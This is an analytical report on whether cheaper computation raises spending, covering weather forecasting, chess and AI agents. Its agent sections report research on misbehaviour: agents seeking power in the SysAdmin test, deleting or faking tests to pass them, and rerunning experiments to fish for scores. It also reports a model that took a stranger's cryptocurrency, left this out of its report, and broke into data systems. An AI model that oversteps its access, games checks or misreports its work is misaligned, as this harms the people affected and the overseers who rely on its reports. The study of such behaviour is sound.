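| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points | 88% |
| Go | Elo rating | 246 points | 49% |
| Weather | Error of three-day temperature forecasts | 0.33°F less | 94% |
| Protein folding | Match to the true structure, out of 100 | 6.7 points | 87% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | Success rate of exploratory offshore wells | 43 percentage points | 85% |

Elo ratings predict results between two players. Someone rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76 percent, counting a draw as half a win.

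In all five fields, steady gains required exponential growth in computation. The average error in three-day forecasts by NOAA, the American weather agency, fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017. NOAA's computing power grew nearly a trillionfold between 1956 and 2017. Thompson and colleagues expect progress in such fields to slow if computation stops getting cheaper, because each further gain would cost ten times as much as the one before.

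In weather forecasting and chess, adding detail or looking further ahead takes much more computation, even though the objective stays the same. A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes, and doubling the resolution takes about eight times the computation. A chess program that considers ten moves at each turn has 10,000 positions to evaluate after four turns and a million after six.

The last column of the table is less informative than it looks, because two long trends can match by coincidence, as with the British lighting series, and satellites and forecasting methods improved in the same years as computers. Thompson and colleagues rely instead on experiments within each field. NOAA, for example, can let a calculation run for two hours, instead of the usual limit of one, to see whether a computer twice as fast would give a better forecast. Such tests are good evidence that computation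 helps, but they don't establish that it accounts for 94 percent of the improvement. The protein-folding result also rests on only five data points, and the oil result on one company, after Thompson and colleagues dropped three others for sparse or implausible data.

They also write that spending on computation rose enormously in all five fields. However, they had actual system costs only for chess and Go, so the study doesn't show whether computation for weather forecasting grew because spending rose or just because machines got cheaper.

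### Fifty years at one forecasting centre

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), supported by 35 countries, forecasts global weather up to about two weeks ahead. ECMWF's *The critical role of high-performance computing in medium-range weather forecasting* describes its computers since 1975, when it rented time on a machine that would have needed 12 days to produce a ten-day forecast. The Cray-1 that replaced it took five hours. The present system, in Bologna, has about 28 million times the performance of the first Cray-1 and uses as much electricity as 15,000 British homes.

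Much of that growth went into a finer grid. Thompson and colleagues report that ECMWF reduced its grid spacing from 210 kilometres in 1979 to 9 kilometres in 2016, which by the eightfold rule takes about 13,000 times as much computation. ECMWF also stopped relying on a single forecast, and says it now runs an ensemble of 51 from slightly different starting conditions to estimate how uncertain the outlook is.

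Multiplying the two gives a factor of about 650,000. The remaining factor of about 40 has to cover everything else, including research, more detailed physics, modelling oceans and sea ice, and combining observations with the model. The physics-based model now takes in 60 million observations a day.

ECMWF replaces or upgrades its computers every four or five years on average, according to Hawkins and Weger in *HPC2020*. It signed a contract with Cray in 2013 to support higher resolution, model improvements and better use of observations (ECMWF, *Contract for new high-performance computing facility signed*, 2013). The present system offered about five times the performance of the previous one, under a four-year contract that ECMWF valued at more than €80 million.

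The Irish Times' *Joining forces to improve weather forecasts* (2024) reports that ECMWF's seven-day forecasts are now about as accurate as its five-day forecasts were in 2000 and its three-day forecasts were in 1980. If increased computation accounts for all four extra days, each extra day took about 70 times as much computation as the previous one. If better observations account for some of the improvement, each day gained through computation took an even larger increase.

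### When forecasts became a thousand times cheaper

In February 2025 ECMWF put into service the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), a model that learns from past weather instead of solving the equations of physics. An ensemble of 51 AIFS forecasts followed in July. According to ECMWF's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the ensemble's errors are typically 5 to 15 percent lower than those of the physics-based system. ECMWF estimates that the ensemble uses about a thousandth of the energy.

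ECMWF kept running and improving its physics-based system and added the learned forecasts. It now makes roughly twice as many forecasts as before, with slightly more computation. A centre that wanted only its existing forecasts could in principle have switched off much of its supercomputer.

There were technical reasons to keep both. AIFS starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, which the physics-based system supplies. Its 31-kilometre grid is also too coarse for some of what users need. By the eightfold rule, a physics-based model on that grid would take about 40 times less computation than one at 9 kilometres, so the coarser grid may account for much of the thousandfold saving.

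ECMWF's existing contract also commits it to paying for the computer until October 2027, so turning it off before then would save little except electricity, and other people always want to use it. Modigliani, Palkovič and colleagues (2026), in *Why ECMWF needs both supercomputing and cloud services*, explain that researchers use the capacity whenever operational forecasts are not running, and that a quarter of the facility goes to the supporting countries.

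ECMWF's next computer is a better test, because the centre could choose a smaller one. In *Procurement of a High Performance Computing Facility (HPCF)* (2025), ECMWF asks suppliers for four groups of processors for physics-based simulation, as many as it has now. It also asks for two groups for running and training learned models, and a large one mainly for training. Learned models make forecasts with less computation, but training them has created new demand for it. In *Computing power is the backbone for sustaining world-leading weather forecasts* (June 2026), ECMWF called investment in computing "not optional" and said it wanted larger ensembles and more complex models.

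ECMWF was addressing the governments that fund it, and public bodies rarely ask for smaller budgets. It had also started planning the new facility by March 2024, almost a year before AIFS went into service. The new computer is therefore weak evidence that forecasts needing less computation raised demand for computing, but fair evidence that they did not reduce it much.

ECMWF stopped running four experimental learned models from outside groups when it introduced the second version of AIFS in 2026, according to its *Implementation of AIFS ENS v2*. This is a small sign of restraint, since those models also needed little computing and ECMWF still dropped them.

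An experimental model described in ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) may provide a sharper test. It predicts the weather directly from observations, without the physics-based estimate of the starting conditions. If it works well enough for routine use, ECMWF will have one less reason to keep a large computer for simulation.

### Chess engines that mostly draw

Chess has a clearer limit than forecasting, because nobody can do better than perfect play, and most experts expect a perfectly played game to be a draw. Thompson and colleagues found a gain of 242 Elo points per tenfold increase in computing, or about 73 per doubling. That is an average over six decades, and recent programs gain less.

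rebel13.nl's *time odds matches* gives results for the program Stockfish 14 playing against copies of itself with more thinking time. Going from one second a move to two added 37 points, and the next three doublings added 35, 15 and 27. When eight seconds played sixteen, 89 percent of the games were draws.

Draws make the improvement look smaller than it is. With that many draws, a program that won every game that wasn't drawn would gain only about 38 Elo points. Stockfish scored 53.4 percent with the longer time, so it must have won nearly 9 percent of the games and lost about 2 percent, a ratio of more than four to one. Adam Hair, who ran similar tests on another program, reports in the forum discussion *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?* that the gain per doubling shrinks much less when he leaves out the draws.

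More thinking time evidently still produces better moves, but they add little to a program's score when the game ends in a draw anyway. In the forum discussion *Doubling of time control*, Kai Laskos extrapolated that the program Komodo would draw every game against itself at a rating of 3700 to 3800, and that further doublings of thinking time would then add nothing. He later withdrew some of his broader claims about how ratings, draws and thinking time are related. If a program did reach that point, not losing would be a satiable goal, meaning that finite resources could fully meet it.

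Thompson and colleagues find that spending on chess computers peaked much earlier, in 1996 and 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue played the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and then fell even as programs became far stronger. Beating the champion was also a satiable goal, and once IBM had done it there was little reason to build a bigger machine. Better software also reduced the need for hardware. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that a modern program could have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 computer.

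### How much computation a fixed objective calls for

A simple model shows how a buyer with a fixed objective should respond to cheaper computation. Suppose that errors cost the buyer V·C^(−a) when it uses C units of computation. V is the loss with one unit, and a measures how quickly more computation reduces it. If computation costs c per unit, the total to minimise is:

V·C^(−a) + c·C

The buyer should keep adding computation until the last unit saves only what it costs. That unit saves aV·C^(−a−1), and setting this equal to c gives the best amount:

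C = (aV/c)^(1/(1+a))

The price elasticity of demand is 1/(1+a), which is below one because a is positive. If a = 1, the elasticity is 0.5, so when the price falls a hundredfold, the buyer uses ten times as much computation and spends a tenth as much on it. As the price approaches zero, use grows without limit and spending approaches zero. The buyer always wants more operations, which satisfies the weaker reading of "more computation", but it devotes fewer resources to them each time the price falls.

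In weather forecasting, a is far smaller than one. Thompson and colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to NOAA's errors and found exponents between 0.02 and 0.04. If losses are proportional to errors, the elasticity is between 0.96 and 0.98. Spending falls as computation gets cheaper, but so slowly that a trillionfold drop in price would leave it at about 40 percent of its original level.

The straight line in the first table fits NOAA's record about equally well and implies an elasticity of exactly one. Each tenfold increase in computation then brings the same benefit, so spending stays constant. The line can't continue forever, because the three-day error falls by a third of a degree with each tenfold increase and would reach zero after nine more.

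Some errors fall much faster. One common way to test whether a large number is prime uses random trials, and each trial cuts the chance of a wrong answer at least fourfold. The loss is then V·e^(−kC), where k measures how much each unit helps, and the best amount is:

C = ln(kV/c)/k

Here computation grows only with the logarithm of the fall in price, so each halving of the price adds the same small number of operations, however many the buyer already uses.

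The table compares the four cases after a hundredfold fall in price. For the last one it assumes that kV/c starts at 1,000.

| How the loss falls | Elasticity | Computation | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, a = 1 | 0.5 | 10 times | a tenth |
| Power law, three-day forecasts (a = 0.036) | 0.97 | 85 times | 85% |
| Straight line against log of computation | 1 | 100 times | unchanged |
| Exponential | 0.14, then falling | 1.7 times | 1.7% |

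A limit on accuracy does not change these results as long as more computation keeps bringing the forecast closer to it. Chaos in the atmosphere, for instance, leaves some error that no computer can remove, but that error adds the same loss at every level of computation, so it does not change the best amount of computation to use.

ECMWF's learned ensemble offers a rough check on the model. Random error in the average of an ensemble shrinks with the square root of the number of forecasts, so a is 0.5 and the elasticity is two-thirds. When the energy needed for each forecast fell a thousandfold, the formula implies that ECMWF should have wanted about 100 times as many forecasts, or some 5,000, for a tenth of the former energy. It launched AIFS with 51, the same number as in the physics-based ensemble and far fewer than the formula implies. Storing thousands of forecasts and sending them to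 users would also cost money, and extra forecasts can't correct errors that all of them share. ECMWF may also have wanted an easy comparison in the first version.

### Assumptions that would reverse the result

Spending falls in this model because the buyer can't do better than having no errors. It also eventually falls for any other objective whose best possible outcome has a finite value, provided each extra operation helps less than the one before. Each operation the buyer purchases must be worth at least its price, so the second half of them must together be worth at least half of what the buyer spends. But as computation gets cheaper and the buyer uses more of it, the value left to gain after the first half shrinks towards zero, so spending must eventually shrink too.

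Some fixed objectives have no such ceiling, because the buyer can always achieve more. Suppose the buyer wants as many of something as possible, and the benefit from computation C is V·C^g, with g between zero and one. The elasticity is then 1/(1−g), which is above one, so spending rises as the price falls. BP's drilling success grew with computation to the power of 0.11, which would give an elasticity of about 1.12 if the value to BP were proportional to that success. This growth cannot continue indefinitely, because the success rate cannot exceed 100 percent.

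Thresholds can also push the elasticity above one for a time. On the computer that ECMWF rented in 1975, a ten-day forecast would have arrived two days after the weather it predicted, so there was no point in running one. Once a faster machine could finish in hours, the amount of computation worth using for ten-day forecasts jumped from none to a great deal. Further improvements then had the usual diminishing returns.

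The derivation also leaves out other inputs. A weather service might replace human forecasters or expensive instruments with computation, and if that were easy enough, the Hicks–Marshall rule implies that its elasticity of demand for computation could exceed one. A chess program also has to keep up with its opponents, and such competition can raise spending, as it did with company websites in the 1990s.

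Finally, the buyer in the model has other uses for its money. A weather service with a fixed budget that it can spend only on computation will spend all of it, so its elasticity is exactly one at any price. The same is true of a buyer that cares only about reducing its errors and has no other way to reduce them. Both would keep spending the same amount as computation got cheaper.

### How fixed these objectives are

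ECMWF does much more than forecast the weather. Its *Fifty years of meeting users’ needs* describes how forecasts of waves, rivers, air pollution and oil spills now use its data. The centre has extended its own predictions to seasons ahead. It also monitors the climate and air quality and supplies information on floods and wildfires for the European Union. *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026) reports that the centre has begun a new reconstruction of more than 75 years of past weather and climate.

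This expansion includes learned models, which take little computation to run. The second version of the AIFS ensemble added 11 wave variables and one for snow. ECMWF's *Newsletter No. 186* gives avalanches, water supplies and disrupted transport as reasons to forecast snow.

Some of these additions also serve the original objective. A model that includes the ocean and snow can predict next week's temperatures better, because the ocean exchanges heat and moisture with the air and snow reflects sunlight. A machine told only to predict temperature would have reason to add both, but not to forecast the path of an oil spill, which ECMWF's users care about because they have beaches and fisheries to protect.

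The elasticity for forecasting is so close to one that a slight widening of the objective is enough to keep spending from falling as computing gets cheaper. With the exponent for three-day forecasts, a hundredfold fall in price reduces spending by 15 percent if V stays the same, but an 18 percent rise in V offsets this. V can also rise without new tasks, because a storm does more damage in a richer country and a good warning is worth more there. A flat or slowly rising computing budget at a weather service is therefore compatible with an almost fixed objective.

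Large increases are harder to explain that way. Hawkins (2025), who heads ECMWF's supercomputing, projected the centre's computing needs to 2075 in a partly speculative presentation. In his low-end projection, computing power grows 121,000-fold and electricity demand reaches 120 megawatts, about 26 times the present average. If the cost of computation is proportional to the energy it uses, the formula implies that accurate forecasts would have to be worth roughly 40 times as much to ECMWF's users as they are now. Their value would have to grow 7 to 8 percent a year for half a century, much faster than European economies grow, so most of the added value would have to come from forecasting new things.

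## AI agents given more computation

With AI agents, researchers can run experiments that they can't run on a national economy or a weather service. They can give an agent more computation, measure how much better it does, and watch whether it tries to get more than they allowed. An agent can benefit from computation without seeking it, as a chess program does when it plays better with more computing time but does nothing to obtain that time.

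### Ways to spend more on an answer

A language model's parameters stay the same after training, but its users can still have it use more computation for each answer. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) lists what they can increase, including the number of attempts, reasoning steps, rounds of checking and calls to outside tools. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) sorts the methods into parallel, sequential and internal scaling. In parallel scaling, the model makes many independent attempts, and a vote or a check is used to choose among them. In sequential scaling, the model improves one answer step by step. In internal scaling, the model adjusts the length of its reasoning to the difficulty of the problem, so the amount of computation depends partly on the model.

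If an AI agent has a 10 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, ten attempts will include at least one success 65 percent of the time, and 50 attempts more than 99 percent of the time. Each attempt cuts the remaining chance of failure by the same proportion, as in the test for prime numbers, so a buyer would soon have little use for more attempts. Real workloads also include much harder problems, on which extra attempts stay useful for longer.

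Someone also has to recognise which attempt succeeded. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* warns that most evaluations of research agents cover only narrow tasks with easily verified results. Anthropic has built teams of Claude agents that work in parallel on one well-specified research problem and share their findings and code. Anthropic suggests that thousands of these agents could in principle do months of human research in hours. If that worked, it would be a large new use of computation.

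Longer reasoning has limits too. In *s1* (2025), a model reached 57 percent accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems with about 7,300 tokens of reasoning. But some of the methods tested eventually stopped helping. Others failed because researchers could not control the length of the reasoning or because the text exceeded the model's context window.

### Twelve hours on one task

ByteDance's Seed research team gave agents much more time in *EdgeBench* (2026). It tested five models on 134 tasks in software, science, optimisation, office work, formal mathematics and games, and generally ran each model three times on each task. Human experts put an average of 57 hours into each task. The agents had 12 hours, during which they could submit work for grading and use the feedback to improve it.

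The table gives average scores out of 100. The last three columns, calculated from the published scores, show how much each doubling of the time added to the average score.

| Model | Score at 2 hours | Score at 12 hours | Gain, 2 to 4 hours | Gain, 4 to 8 hours | Gain, 6 to 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 51.3 | 6.7 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 48.4 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
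| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 39.3 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 37.4 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 31.0 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 2.0 |

Four of the five curves flatten even when time is measured in doublings. The exception is GLM-5.1, which gained about as much from each doubling as from the one before. Hours are only a rough measure of computation, because an agent may spend some of them waiting for a program to finish.

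The averages are much smoother than the individual runs. In one attempt to reconstruct a gravitational-wave signal, a GPT-5.5 agent made 224 submissions. Only 27 of them improved its best score by at least a tenth of a point, and these helped raise the score from 42.8 to 67.0.

The ByteDance team found that this formula fits the averages closely:

S(t) = M/(1 + (h/t)^β)

S is the score after t hours, M is the ceiling the curve approaches, h is the time it takes to get halfway to M, and β sets how steeply the score climbs. A curve of the same shape fitted runs of up to 72 hours on 18 of the tasks. The team cautions that M applies to the range they measured and may not be an absolute limit.

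The formula also gives a price elasticity of demand, if a buyer values every point equally and pays a constant price per hour. As in the weather example, the buyer should stop when the last hour is worth only what it costs. The elasticity is then:

ε = 1/(1 + β(2x − 1))

Here x is the share of the ceiling already reached. Cheaper computation raises spending while x is below one half, because the elasticity is above one in that range. Once x passes one half, the elasticity falls below one and cheaper computation reduces spending.

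A curve through Opus 4.8's scores at two, four and eight hours has a ceiling of about 54 and a β of about 1.06, and it predicts the 12-hour score almost exactly. Opus 4.8 would have passed halfway to that ceiling within its first hour, while GLM-5.1 took about six hours to get halfway to its own. At 12 hours, the elasticity is about 0.5 for Opus 4.8 and about 0.95 for GLM-5.1. These estimates are rough, especially for GLM-5.1, whose calculated ceiling of 66 is far above any score it reached.

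On a given set of tasks, a more skilled agent can sooner reach the point where more computation adds little to its score. Opus 4.8 scored about as high in two hours as GPT-5.4 did in 12. As computation got cheaper, a skilled agent's owner would have reason to spend more only if they moved on to harder tasks or valued the last few points much more than the first.

The way an agent uses its time also matters. On 17 of the tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 43.0 in one continuous 12-hour run, in which it could build on its earlier work. It scored 36.1 when the team split the time into six fresh starts and kept the best result.

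OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes a starker case. ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently agents learn unfamiliar games, compared with people. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public games with the benchmark's official software. After OpenAI let the model keep its earlier reasoning and condense its history when that grew too long, the score rose to 38.3 percent and the model produced a sixth as many tokens. At least over the range OpenAI tested, managing the model's context better helped more than letting it produce more tokens.

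### Budgets left unused

Some agents stop long before their budget runs out. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025) tested agents on BrowseComp, a set of questions that require persistent web searching. With a limit of ten searches and ten page visits, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 10.3 percent correctly. With both limits raised to 100, its accuracy rose only to 12.6 percent, and it averaged 14 searches and 1.4 page visits. It stopped when it had an answer that seemed sufficient or when it got stuck.

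Liu and colleagues then added a short note after each tool call, giving the number of calls used and remaining. With the limit of 100 calls, accuracy rose to 14.6 percent. With a limit of ten, the agent with the note scored 12.8 percent, slightly better than the agent without it at a limit of 100. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also improved with the note.

This is poor evidence for or against demand for more computation. An agent without information about its remaining budget can hardly show demand for the 86 searches it has left. The note also told the agent to make the best use of the available resources, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the budget information from the effect of the instruction to use the budget.

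A more elaborate system from Liu and colleagues reached 24.6 percent accuracy by planning around the budget and checking each answer. Much of the benefit came from the designers programming it to keep starting new attempts until the budget ran out. When the researchers let it stop at the first answer that passed its own check, accuracy was 18.7 percent.

*InnovatorBench*, which tested agents on 20 AI research tasks, found a similar weakness in those using models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4. The agents needed more than 11 hours to reach their best results, but they were impatient and managed resources badly. Like a person with the same habits, they might seek more computation and still waste it.

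### Longer reasoning, worse answers

More computation can also lower accuracy. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which longer reasoning has this effect. In one task, they told the model that it had an apple and an orange, added irrelevant probabilities or computer code, and asked how many fruits it had. The answer was always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost perfect with little or no reasoning, but with long reasoning its accuracy fell to 85 to 90 percent when the distraction was mathematical and to about 80 percent when it was code.

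In those tests the researchers set the reasoning budget. They also let each model reason freely about the same question five times and compared its shorter answers with its longer ones. When DeepSeek R1 reasoned freely about questions with five mathematical distractions, its accuracy fell from 70 percent for shorter answers to 30 percent for longer ones. It showed no such fall when the researchers set the budget. Claude Opus 4 solved more logic puzzles with a larger budget, but when it reasoned freely, its longer answers were less accurate than its shorter ones.

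A confused model may well reason for longer, so long reasoning can result from a mistake rather than cause it. Tests with a set budget are therefore better evidence that extra computation hurts performance. In those tests, it still hurt Claude Opus 4 on the fruit question, but it hurt OpenAI's o3 much less.

Gema and colleagues built these tasks to expose the problem, and accuracy stayed high on standard arithmetic tests as reasoning got longer. Their results do not show how often the problem occurs in ordinary use, and the models they tested are from 2025. The rising curves in *EdgeBench* cannot show whether newer models have overcome it, because the benchmark records each agent's best score so far. That score never falls, even if the agent's work gets worse during its last six hours.

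### Three thousand GPU-hours

A large computing budget also doesn't guarantee a good idea. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which agents had to invent a training method for language models. Human researchers had recently published a method that lets a model learn from its own earlier mistakes, but GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen it. Each got 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments, worth thousands of dollars, but no internet access.

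Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement over an existing baseline, and Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's figure would be 35 percent without adjusting for how much its method slowed training. Even Sol's gain seems to have come from methods it had already learned.

Each model had only one budget, so the test doesn't show what ten times as many GPU-hours would have done. But the models seem to have lacked good ideas and careful execution as much as computation. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, did not fully match the human method even though they had probably seen it in training. Results like these may soon be out of date. In November 2026 the evaluation organisation METR reported that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities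 are improving rapidly*).

Both of the original models spent computation on repeating nearly identical training runs rather than on research, so that chance could make a useless method look better. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model being trained that happened to score well.

An agent that repeats an experiment and reports only the best score can always use more computation. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5 and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. The reported score keeps rising with more runs, though the method gets no better. An observer who saw only the GPU bill could mistake this for research that kept benefiting from more computation.

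### Tests for unprompted resource-seeking

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested whether agents try to acquire resources on their own initiative. It put seven models in charge of a simulated Linux computer and gave them routine jobs, such as setting up remote logins or creating a user account. Attempts to acquire resources, evade oversight or resist being stopped counted as power-seeking if they went beyond what the job required.

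Researchers ran each model under four conditions: the tasks alone, a threat to terminate the agent if it passed fewer than 70 percent of its tests, a warning that reviewers would look for shortcuts, and both the threat and the warning. An AI judge flagged power-seeking in 51 of 2,800 tasks, and human reviewers agreed in 40 cases, or 1.4 percent of all tasks. They found no missed cases in a sample of the unflagged tasks.

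The threat of termination made no clear difference. The judge flagged 2 percent of tasks in the baseline and 1 percent under the threat alone, a gap of about seven tasks.

As a control, Azarm and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire extra privileges, widen its role and resist termination. The judge flagged all 40 of these runs, which shows that it can detect blatant power-seeking. It could still miss small, unprompted steps toward power, which are harder to spot.

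Separate scores for acquiring resources averaged 0.9 percent. GPT-5 mini scored highest, at 3.7 percent, but the judge that assessed its overall behaviour flagged only 0.8 percent of its tasks as power-seeking. Acquiring resources includes needless data collection and network exploration as well as taking processing time, so the rate for computation alone must have been lower.

The models also had little reason to seek more computation, since a faster processor does not help much in creating a user account. The experiment is fair evidence that these models rarely grab resources in routine work, but much weaker evidence about how an agent would behave if a thousand more GPUs would help with its task.

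Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall rate, 5.6 percent, but Azarm and colleagues attribute much of it to mistakes that can look like ambition. The model could see the names of later tasks in the queue and often started on them without being asked, guessing what they required.

### A score, an instruction or more computation

Agents in the same experiment put effort into their scores. Claude Opus 4.6 kept checking its pass rate and went back to fix failed tasks when the rate was below 70 percent. GPT-5.2 spent 15 turns struggling to set up a server and then deleted the test. GPT-5 mini could not build a piece of software, so it wrote a fake version that gave the answers needed to pass the test.

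Opus 4.6 used extra computation to raise its score, but the two cheats saved computation. Deleting a test takes one command, but passing it honestly might have taken many more turns. An agent that mainly pursues a high score will seek more computation only when using it is the easiest way to raise the score.

Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks*, describes a real incident in which an OpenAI model without funds for a coding task spent test cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet and left this out of its report. In other cases, OpenAI asked models to look up public data, and they broke into the systems behind it and took non-public records.

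The model that used the wallet took money it had no right to because its task called for it. This is a small example of both instrumental convergence, with money as the means, and an agent carrying an instruction too far. Nothing in the incident suggests that the model sought more money than the task required, let alone that it sought computation. If its need for money ended with the task, its goal was satiable, even though it met that need by theft.

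These motives would lead to different behaviour. If an agent wants a score, it should stop seeking computation once the score cannot rise. If it is taking an instruction too far, a clear limit in the instruction should restrain it. An agent that wanted computation for its own sake would keep acquiring it in both situations. Instrumental convergence requires only a goal that more computation would keep serving, not a motive as strange as that.

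### More capable agents

An agent that leaves most of its budget unused may lack the skill to use it. The search agents often stopped because they were stuck, and a better agent would have had another idea to try. Agents' skill is improving fast. On 18 of its tasks, *EdgeBench* found that a model from April 2026 gained roughly eight times as many points in two hours as one from September 2025. More capable agents will probably find good uses for budgets that today's agents waste, which would give them more reason to seek computation, if they seek it at all.

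Training makes it harder to infer an agent's motives from its behavior. Developers train models to finish with an answer and to respect permissions, and either habit could hide an interest in resources that different training would reveal. Training can also produce behavior that only looks like such an interest. If a developer rewards persistence, an agent may use every token it has because long efforts earned higher rewards, whether or not they help with the current task.

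The tests of motive were also short. Each task in *SysAdmin* allowed at most 25 turns, and Azarm and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too few for agents to develop a strategy of acquiring resources. Tasks that took 16 to 20 turns had a power-seeking rate of 8.7 percent, compared with 1.0 percent for those that took five or fewer. Longer tasks offer more chances to misbehave, which could explain much of the difference. For the same reason, rates from short tasks may understate how often agents would seek power over days of work.

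The models also ran at their default reasoning settings, which may matter. Gema and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 expressed a stronger wish to preserve itself when it reasoned for longer. They measured answers to questions, not actions, but the result suggests that a model's tendencies may change with the amount of reasoning.

Low rates also add up over many tasks. If an agent has a 1.4 percent chance of overreaching on each task, and the tasks are independent, it has about a 76 percent chance of overreaching at least once in 100 tasks. Most such cases would be minor, like those in the experiment. With a more capable agent, a single successful attempt to obtain computing power could matter far more than the average rate.

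A more direct experiment would give agents a task that clearly benefits from computation and a fixed allowance that nothing stops them from exceeding. Researchers could then vary how much extra computation would help. If agents took more only when it raised their scores, that would support the instrumental account, and the amount they took would show how quickly their demand levelled off.

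## How much of the growth came from human wants

People or organisations paid for nearly all the computation and light in these cases, and they kept thinking of new uses for them, which a machine pursuing one goal might not do. The growth is therefore better evidence about such a machine if it came mainly from falling prices than if it came from people's changing wants.

### The cases compared

| Case | What became cheaper | Did use level off? | Did spending level off? | Who wanted the output | What limited use |
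|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers to the early 2000s | Computation | No | Business hardware did after 1987, as a share of GDP | Governments, firms, households | Users' time, the cost of software |
| Devices and data centres since 2010 | Computation | Device sales did, operations did not | Not in data centres | Phone and internet users, firms | Attention, market maturity, chip supply |
| Language-model tokens | Answers of a given quality | No | For some weeks in autumn 2026 | Firms and developers | Tasks that staff could think of and check |
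| Light in Britain | Lumen-hours | Growth slowed late in the twentieth century | Yes, around 1900 | Households and firms | Eyesight, waking hours, space |
| Weather forecasting | Computation | No | No sign of it | Governments and forecast users | Shrinking gains in accuracy |
| Chess | Computation | No clear record | Yes, after 1997 | Programmers and players | Draws, and a champion already beaten |
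| AI agents | Nothing (researchers raised the budget) | Some agents stopped early | Researchers set it | The researchers | Skill and ideas |

The European weather centre, ECMWF, gives a rough idea of how much computing can grow without new wants, because its objective has changed relatively little. Its computing performance has grown about 28-million-fold since its first Cray-1 in the late 1970s, or nearly 50 percent a year. At that rate it would grow about 4,000-fold in 21 years, compared with growth of about 15,000-fold in the total capacity of the world's general-purpose computers in the 21 years to 2007.

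The periods and measures differ, and ECMWF took on some new tasks. Even so, its computing growth came within about a factor of four of the world's, though its objective was almost fixed. Falling prices and a fairly steady budget were therefore probably enough to produce most of the rise in operations. Changing wants matter much more for spending, since a small difference in elasticity determines whether a budget grows or shrinks.

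Forecasting is also a favourable example because more computation keeps improving accuracy, though slowly. A buyer who only wanted to test whether certain numbers were prime would have increased its use of computation very little.

### Five sources of growth

Substitution is the source of growth that would most clearly also apply to a lone agent with one fixed goal. Tevlin and Whelan's estimate for American businesses suggests that substitution alone can raise the elasticity above one, at least until there is nothing left to replace.

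The output effect normally comes from customers. A lone agent has no customers, so whether it would try to produce more depends on its goal. An agent told to make as many paperclips as possible would always try to make more, but one told to forecast tomorrow's temperature would only try to make its forecast more accurate.

Some new uses of computing, such as ECMWF's ocean model, serve an old goal, while others, such as computer games, serve new ones. An agent with a fixed goal would have no reason to adopt new goals unless they helped it achieve the fixed one.

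Growth in the number of users accounts for some of the growth in computing, but probably not most of it. Even if a hundred times as many people had used computers in 2007 as in 1986, capacity per user would still have risen about 150-fold. A lone agent's demand could not grow by adding users, because it is always a single user. It also has no rivals, so it would lack the demand that comes from competition, as with company websites and chess programs.

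None of the records measures all five sources separately. Computer sales statistics, for example, count a machine that replaces a typewriter the same way as one that runs games, and the same machine often does both.

### Keynes on needs

Economists have long debated whether human wants have a limit. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in the more advanced countries would rise four- to eightfold within a hundred years. He thought this could end what he called the economic problem, the struggle for subsistence.

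Keynes divided needs into absolute ones, which people feel whatever others have, and relative ones, which they feel only if meeting them puts them above their fellows. He thought relative needs might be insatiable, "for the higher the general level, the higher still are they," but he expected people to satisfy their absolute needs sooner than most of his readers supposed. He thought they would then turn to non-economic pursuits, and three hours' work a day would be enough for most of them.

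The hundred years are nearly over, and few people work a fifteen-hour week. Relative needs may be one reason. Another is that people have come to want goods that did not exist in 1930, such as web search. Many people would now feel deprived without it, even if their neighbours had no access to it either. A person's absolute needs can therefore grow, which Keynes's argument does not allow for.

### Goods that reach a limit and goods that replace them

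An Engel curve plots household spending on a good against income. It is named after Ernst Engel, a German statistician who studied the relationship systematically in 1857. The curve for food rises steeply at low incomes and then flattens, so food takes up a smaller share of a rich household's budget than of a poor one's. Economists use the term satiation when a good's curve becomes completely flat, meaning that richer households spend no more on the good than somewhat less rich ones.

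Chai and Moneta (2014), in *Escaping Satiation Dynamics*, estimated Engel curves for 18 categories of British spending in 1974, 1986 and 2001. They did not assume a shape for the curves, because a formula with a built-in ceiling would have produced satiation in every category. They adjusted for inflation, and most of their results cover only households of two or three people, to limit differences in family size.

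In 1974 all 18 curves flattened at some level of income, but only five flattened clearly enough to pass Chai and Moneta's stricter statistical test: those for footwear, furniture, audiovisual equipment, domestic services, and postage and telephones. By 2001 only three of the 18 passed the stricter test, and four showed no satiation at all. The spending level at which the curve flattened had risen in ten categories, nearly quadrupling for clothing, but had fallen to a fifth of its 1974 level for milk.

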